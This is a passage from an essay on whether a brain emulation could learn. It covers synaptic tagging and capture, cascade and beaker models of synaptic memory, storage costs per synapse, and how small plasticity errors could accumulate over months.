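An emulation could pass a blind test like this and still be unable to form new memories. If its parameters never changed, it could respond to cues from the past, but it would lose all trace of a new event once the activity it caused had died down. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the possibility that an emulation of electrical structure alone, with no learning, would be useful and fairly easy to make. Zanichelli and colleagues, however, say that a model has to capture how the brain changes over time.

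The obvious human comparison is anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. The best-known patient, Henry Molaison, had surgery for epilepsy in 1953 that removed much of the hippocampus on both sides. He could hold a conversation and remember his childhood, but he forgot new people within minutes after they left the room.

An emulation with fixed parameters would not improve at anything. Molaison got better at tracing a star in a mirror over several days, though he didn't remember practising, because other parts of his brain could still learn. But he also lost memories from the years before his operation, while the emulation could keep nearly all of its memories up to the scan. It would also have a complete hippocampus. It would lack rules for changing its synapses, but programmers could add those later.

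### Rules in place of chemistry

A brain that learns has to change its synapses quickly, select which changes will last, stabilise them, and keep its overall activity within bounds. Proteins carry out much of this, but a model can describe each process with a few numbers.

| What the brain does | What the model tracks | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes synapses quickly | Recent spikes, or calcium at the synapse | Strengthen if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one |
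| Selects which changes last | A tag at each synapse and the supply of new protein | Keep a change only if tag and protein are present together |
| Stabilises them | One or more slow variables per synapse | Move the slow variable to a state that maintains itself |
| Keeps activity within bounds | Each neuron's firing rate | Weaken inputs if the neuron fires too much |

*Plastic Arbor*, which presents software for simulating synapses that change, gives a common rule for the first row. With a starting strength of 1, one pair of spikes changes the synapse by

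+0.01 × e^(−gap/20) if the sending neuron fires first

−0.0105 × e^(−gap/20) if the receiving neuron fires first

where the gap is in milliseconds. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse becomes 0.6% stronger. The rule contains no NMDA receptors or kinases, only their combined effect. A more realistic version tracks the amount of calcium at the synapse, strengthening it when calcium is high and weakening it when calcium is moderate, so that firing rates matter as well as timing.

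Rules like these are unstable on their own. Stronger synapses make neurons fire together more often, which strengthens the synapses further. Homeostatic plasticity, the adjustment of synapses to keep a neuron's activity steady, counteracts this. In the simplest rule in *Plastic Arbor*, each spike that arrives at a synapse strengthens it by a fixed amount, and each spike the receiving neuron fires weakens it by the same amount. This rule kept a simulated neuron firing at about 50 spikes per second while another of its inputs varied. When that input stopped for ten seconds, the adjustable synapse reached its upper limit and could not fully compensate.

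### Synaptic tagging and capture

The best-studied rule for selecting which changes last comes from experiments on slices of rat hippocampus. In *Synaptic tagging and long term potentiation*, Frey and Morris (1997) stimulated two separate inputs to the same group of neurons. Weak stimulation of one input normally produces only early LTP, but it produced late LTP if the other input had already received strong, repeated stimulation. Strong stimulation given while an inhibitor blocked protein synthesis also produced late LTP, if the other input had been strongly stimulated before the block.

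They proposed that stimulation leaves a temporary tag at a synapse, and that strong stimulation also makes the neuron produce proteins that any tagged synapse can capture. The tag decays in less than three hours. On this account, the weak stimulation can also come first, as long as its tag is still there when the proteins arrive. Frey and Morris tested that order in *Weak before strong*. Similarly, rats that receive training too weak for a lasting memory can remember it if they explore an unfamiliar place at around the same time.

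The process needs only three variables. *L* is the lasting part of a synapse's weight, *T* is the tag at that synapse, and *P* is the protein that all the neuron's synapses share:

d*L*/d*t* = *T* × *P*

*A Model of Late Long-Term Potentiation Simulates Aspects of Memory Maintenance* similarly makes a synapse grow in proportion to the overlap of tag (*T*) and protein (*P*). In this example, any stimulation sets *T* to 1 at the stimulated synapse, but only strong stimulation sets *P* to 1. Both then decay as e^(−*t*), with *t* in hours. Afterwards, a slow two-state switch like the one described earlier keeps the change if *L* has passed 0.2. Otherwise, the change fades.

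Suppose synapse A receives weak stimulation at 12:00 and synapse B, on the same neuron, receives strong stimulation at 12:30. By 12:30, A's tag has fallen to e^(−0.5), or 0.61. From then on, tag and protein both decay, so their product falls as e^(−2*t*), and the area under that curve is 0.5. A therefore gains 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.30, which is enough to last.

| Synapse | Stimulation | Tag at 12:30 | Final *L* | Outcome |
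|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weak at 12:00 | 0.61 | 0.30 | Lasts |
| B | Strong at 12:30 | 1 | 0.50 | Lasts |
| C | Weak at 10:30 | 0.14 | 0.07 | Fades |
| D | None | 0 | 0 | No change |

Without the strong stimulation, *P* would stay at 0 and A would fade too. With these numbers, the effect of a weak event lasts if the event falls within about 55 minutes of a strong one, in either order. All four synapses have access to the same protein, so the information about which of them to strengthen is in the tags, not the protein.

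*Tag-Trigger-Consolidation* (Clopath, Ziegler and colleagues, 2008) presents a fuller model along these lines. In the model, weak stimulation of 100 synapses strengthened them by 15%, and the change disappeared over two hours. The change lasted if another group of synapses was strongly stimulated 30 minutes before or after, but not if the strong stimulation came two hours before. This matches the classic experiments. Clopath and colleagues speculated that their slow variable might correspond to PKMζ activity or to clusters of AMPA receptors, but wrote that for the model's function "the exact biochemical signaling chain is irrelevant".

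That is right about the form of the rule, but its numbers still come from chemistry. The protein in *Plastic Arbor* decays with a time constant of an hour, while the tag in *A Model of Late Long-Term Potentiation* has one of just over three hours, which would make the window much wider. The thresholds matter too. *Induction and Consolidation of Calcium-Based Homo- and Heterosynaptic Potentiation and Depression* describes experiments in which a very weak stimulus did not benefit from strong stimulation an hour earlier, but a slightly stronger one did. So there seems to be a low threshold for setting a tag and a higher one for making protein.

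Neuromodulators such as dopamine influence the higher threshold. In Clopath and colleagues' model, fewer tags are needed to trigger protein production when there is more background dopamine. *Neuromodulator-dependent synaptic tagging and capture retroactively controls neural coding* also makes protein production depend on a neuromodulator. An emulation that left out dopamine might recall old memories well but keep the wrong new ones.

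Tags and proteins also matter at the moment of the scan. If someone had a dull conversation an hour before preservation, their memory of it might exist only in early changes and tags. Researchers would have to measure the tags to give the emulation the same chance of remembering the conversation, or accept that some memories from the last few hours before preservation would fade.

Luboeinski and Tetzlaff (2021) showed in *Memory consolidation and improvement by synaptic tagging and capture in recurrent neural networks* that these rules can work in a whole network. They simulated 2,000 neurons, without modelling any individual proteins, and strongly stimulated 150 of the neurons in three brief pulses. Ten seconds later, stimulating half of the 150 made the other half fire more than neurons outside the group. This still happened after eight simulated hours, and recall had improved.

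The network managed this only when inhibition was within a certain range. With too little inhibition, activity spread through the whole network, as in an epileptic seizure, and with too much, the activity started by the cue died out. The network also had only one memory to keep, whereas a brain has to store new memories in synapses that already hold old ones.

### Why one number per synapse may not be enough

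Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, calculated how quickly new memories overwrite old ones. In the simplest case, each synapse is either weak or strong, and an event that could change it comes along every five seconds. A memory is detectable as long as its trace is larger than the random variation that later changes cause. If every such event takes effect, the memory lasts for roughly

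lifetime = 5 seconds × ln √*N*

where *N* is the number of synapses. A million synapses hold the memory for about 30 seconds, and a billion for only about a minute.

Making synapses harder to change helps memories last longer but makes them weaker to begin with. With the best probability of change, a million synapses hold a memory for about half an hour, but even a new memory is less than three times as strong as the noise.

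Fusi and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving each synapse hidden states. A synapse is still either weak or strong, but each strength has a series of states, each half as likely to switch to the other strength as the one before it. If a strong synapse receives another strengthening event, it gets no stronger but may move to a state that is less likely to switch. New memories can then change the synapses that switch easily while old memories persist in the others, and the memory trace fades with a long tail instead of exponentially.

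They roughly estimated that this kind of fading would preserve a memory in a million synapses for about 14 hours, but that estimate leaves out a constant factor. The formula they fitted to their simulations gives about 70 minutes for a synapse with 15 states per strength. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021) describes the lifetime as proportional to the square root of the number of synapses, which also suggests a little over an hour. That is still more than a hundred times longer than 30 seconds.

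Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a chain of variables that behaves like a row of connected beakers. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength. Learning adds or removes liquid there, and the change spreads slowly through ever narrower tubes to ever larger beakers. Liquid also flows back, so the larger beakers pull the first one towards its long-term level after each disturbance. This makes the lifetime of a memory grow almost in proportion to the number of synapses. Benna and Fusi estimate that this could increase capacity by a factor of nearly ten million in a human brain, which has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses.

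These extra variables take up storage. Fifteen hidden states for each of two strengths make 30 states, or 4.9 bits per synapse, compared with one bit for the strength alone. One of Benna and Fusi's examples has 12 variables with 35 levels each:

12 × log₂ 35 ≈ 62 bits

The slower variables need fewer levels. If the number falls evenly from 35 for the fastest variable to 2 for the slowest, the total is about 46 bits per synapse. For 10¹⁴ synapses that is around 580 terabytes, compared with 59 terabytes at the 4.7 bits that spine size can hold. This tenfold increase in storage is inconvenient but would hardly prevent emulation.

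Finding the hidden values in a preserved brain would be much harder than storing them, because two synapses with the same strength and size could differ in how easily they change. In the model of Fusi and colleagues, an emulation that had every strength right but started every synapse in its most flexible state would recall correctly at first. But the next event at each synapse would be as likely to weaken it as to strengthen it, so about half the synapses would switch within seconds, including synapses that had held a memory for years.

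It is uncertain how far this applies to real brains. Both models assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that an ideal observer can read every synapse. Nobody has shown that a synapse has close to 12 such variables. Benna and Fusi suggest strengthening and weakening a synapse at random about a thousand times and measuring how slowly its strength becomes uncorrelated with its earlier values. Zenke and Laborieux (2024) write in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* that the cascade model has so far had limited success in artificial networks, possibly because real data don't meet its assumptions.

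The problem it addresses is real, though. Zenke and Laborieux describe a network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then twos from threes. After the second task, its accuracy on the first fell close to chance. The same network could learn all ten digits when it trained on them together, so it forgot because of its learning rule, not because it lacked capacity. Never forgetting doesn't solve the problem either, because a Hopfield network can't recall any of its patterns once it has stored more than about 14 for every 100 units.

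The brain may also protect memories in ways that no single synapse can. One may be the gradual transfer of memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex, which an emulation might need to reproduce. Euronews' *Scientists uncover how the brain adds new information to an existing memory* (2026) reports Spanish research in which particular hippocampal neurons protected existing memories while the brain stored new information.

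### Can researchers copy learning without understanding it?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone could emulate a brain just by modelling each neuron from its measured responses to inputs and connecting the models. One reason is that some changes are too slow to show up in such measurements. For example, learned avoidance of a taste can form when sickness follows hours later, but not when it follows within minutes. In the insular cortex, a new taste sets off two molecular changes that begin 15 to 30 minutes later. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. Someone who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depended only on the last few seconds would be unable to make sense of the data.

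Byrnes gives other examples, including gene activity that changes over hours in glia, and receptors that set off long chains of reactions instead of opening a channel. Byrnes agrees with most neuroscientists that human learning mainly changes synapses, but thinks information stored in the nucleus still matters too much to ignore. The deeper objection is that researchers can't tell whether their model of a mechanism is good enough if they don't know what the mechanism is for. Researchers took decades to build a model that explained how certain neurons release oxytocin in bursts during breastfeeding, even though they knew what the model had to reproduce.

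Researchers could try to avoid modelling the biology by filming a mouse constantly, training an artificial network to behave like it, and then training another network to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. The result might behave convincingly like a mouse. But the first network would lack any memory that never affected the mouse's behaviour during filming, and slow learning would show up only in very long recordings. By the definition used here, a copy trained on behaviour alone would be a simulation, not an emulation.

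Another reply is to measure more, such as the gene activity of every cell, but that would help only if researchers knew how the measured properties affect learning. Byrnes also cited the failure to reproduce all the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the worm now reproduce specific behaviours, which weakens this example but does not refute it.

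Synaptic tagging is a slow molecular process, and three variables capture much of what it does. But researchers discovered it by stimulating two inputs at different times, and tests of one input at a time would have missed it. So Byrnes is probably right that a faithful emulation requires some understanding of how brains learn, but that doesn't mean the emulation has to include the molecules.

The rules of learning are probably much the same from one brain to another, like other properties of a cell type, so researchers could work them out in living animals. Only the individual settings, such as hidden states and tags, would have to come from the preserved brain.

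### Small errors over months

If an emulation's parameters are fixed, a synapse that is 1% too strong today will still be 1% too strong next year. Once the emulation learns, each change to a synapse affects the activity that causes the next change, so small errors can add up.

Suppose a synapse has one plasticity event every five seconds, or 17,280 a day, half of them strengthening and half weakening. Each event should change the synapse's strength by a thousandth of its range, but the model makes each strengthening 1% too large. The average error per event is then 0.000005 of the range, which nobody could detect in a single recall. After a day the accumulated error is nearly 9% of the range, and after 12 days it alone could push the synapse from the bottom of its range to the top. This bias would not cancel out across synapses, just as a systematic error in a scan would not.

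The models that hold memories longest can be particularly sensitive to such a bias. In Benna and Fusi's beaker model, memory tolerates large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes, but gets drastically worse if strengthening and weakening are out of balance or if the beakers leak. They expect real synapses to rely on homeostatic mechanisms to maintain this balance. An emulation would need these mechanisms too, but if many synapses had already reached their upper limit, turning them all down together would restore normal activity without restoring the differences between them that held the memories.

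If recalling a memory makes it fragile, as in reconsolidation, an emulation with a slightly wrong rule for restabilising memories would also gradually damage the memories it recalled most often.

Even a perfect set of equations wouldn't make two runs identical. *Plastic Arbor* ran the same tagging model in different simulators. Single synapses matched closely, but whole networks differed in detail because they amplified small numerical differences. Recall still worked in both simulators. This kind of divergence is probably harmless, as it is for a single recall. An emulation has to keep its old memories and go on learning at a normal rate, but it doesn't have to become the person its original would have become.

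Damage may also be hard to notice from inside the network. Zenke and Laborieux describe a simulation in which groups of neurons learned to respond to three different stimuli. Without consolidation, the synapses bringing in signals from outside slowly lost what they had learned, and one group then stayed active whatever the stimulus.

Researchers could look for such problems by emulating trained mice and running the emulations for months of simulated time. They would test the old memories at intervals, teach the emulations new tasks, and compare the results with those of living mice that had the same training. *Plastic Arbor* simulated its eight hours quickly by calculating only the slow changes between learning and recall, without the spikes. That shortcut would not work for an emulation that was awake and learning all day, so a test lasting months would need far more computing than any test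 of recall.
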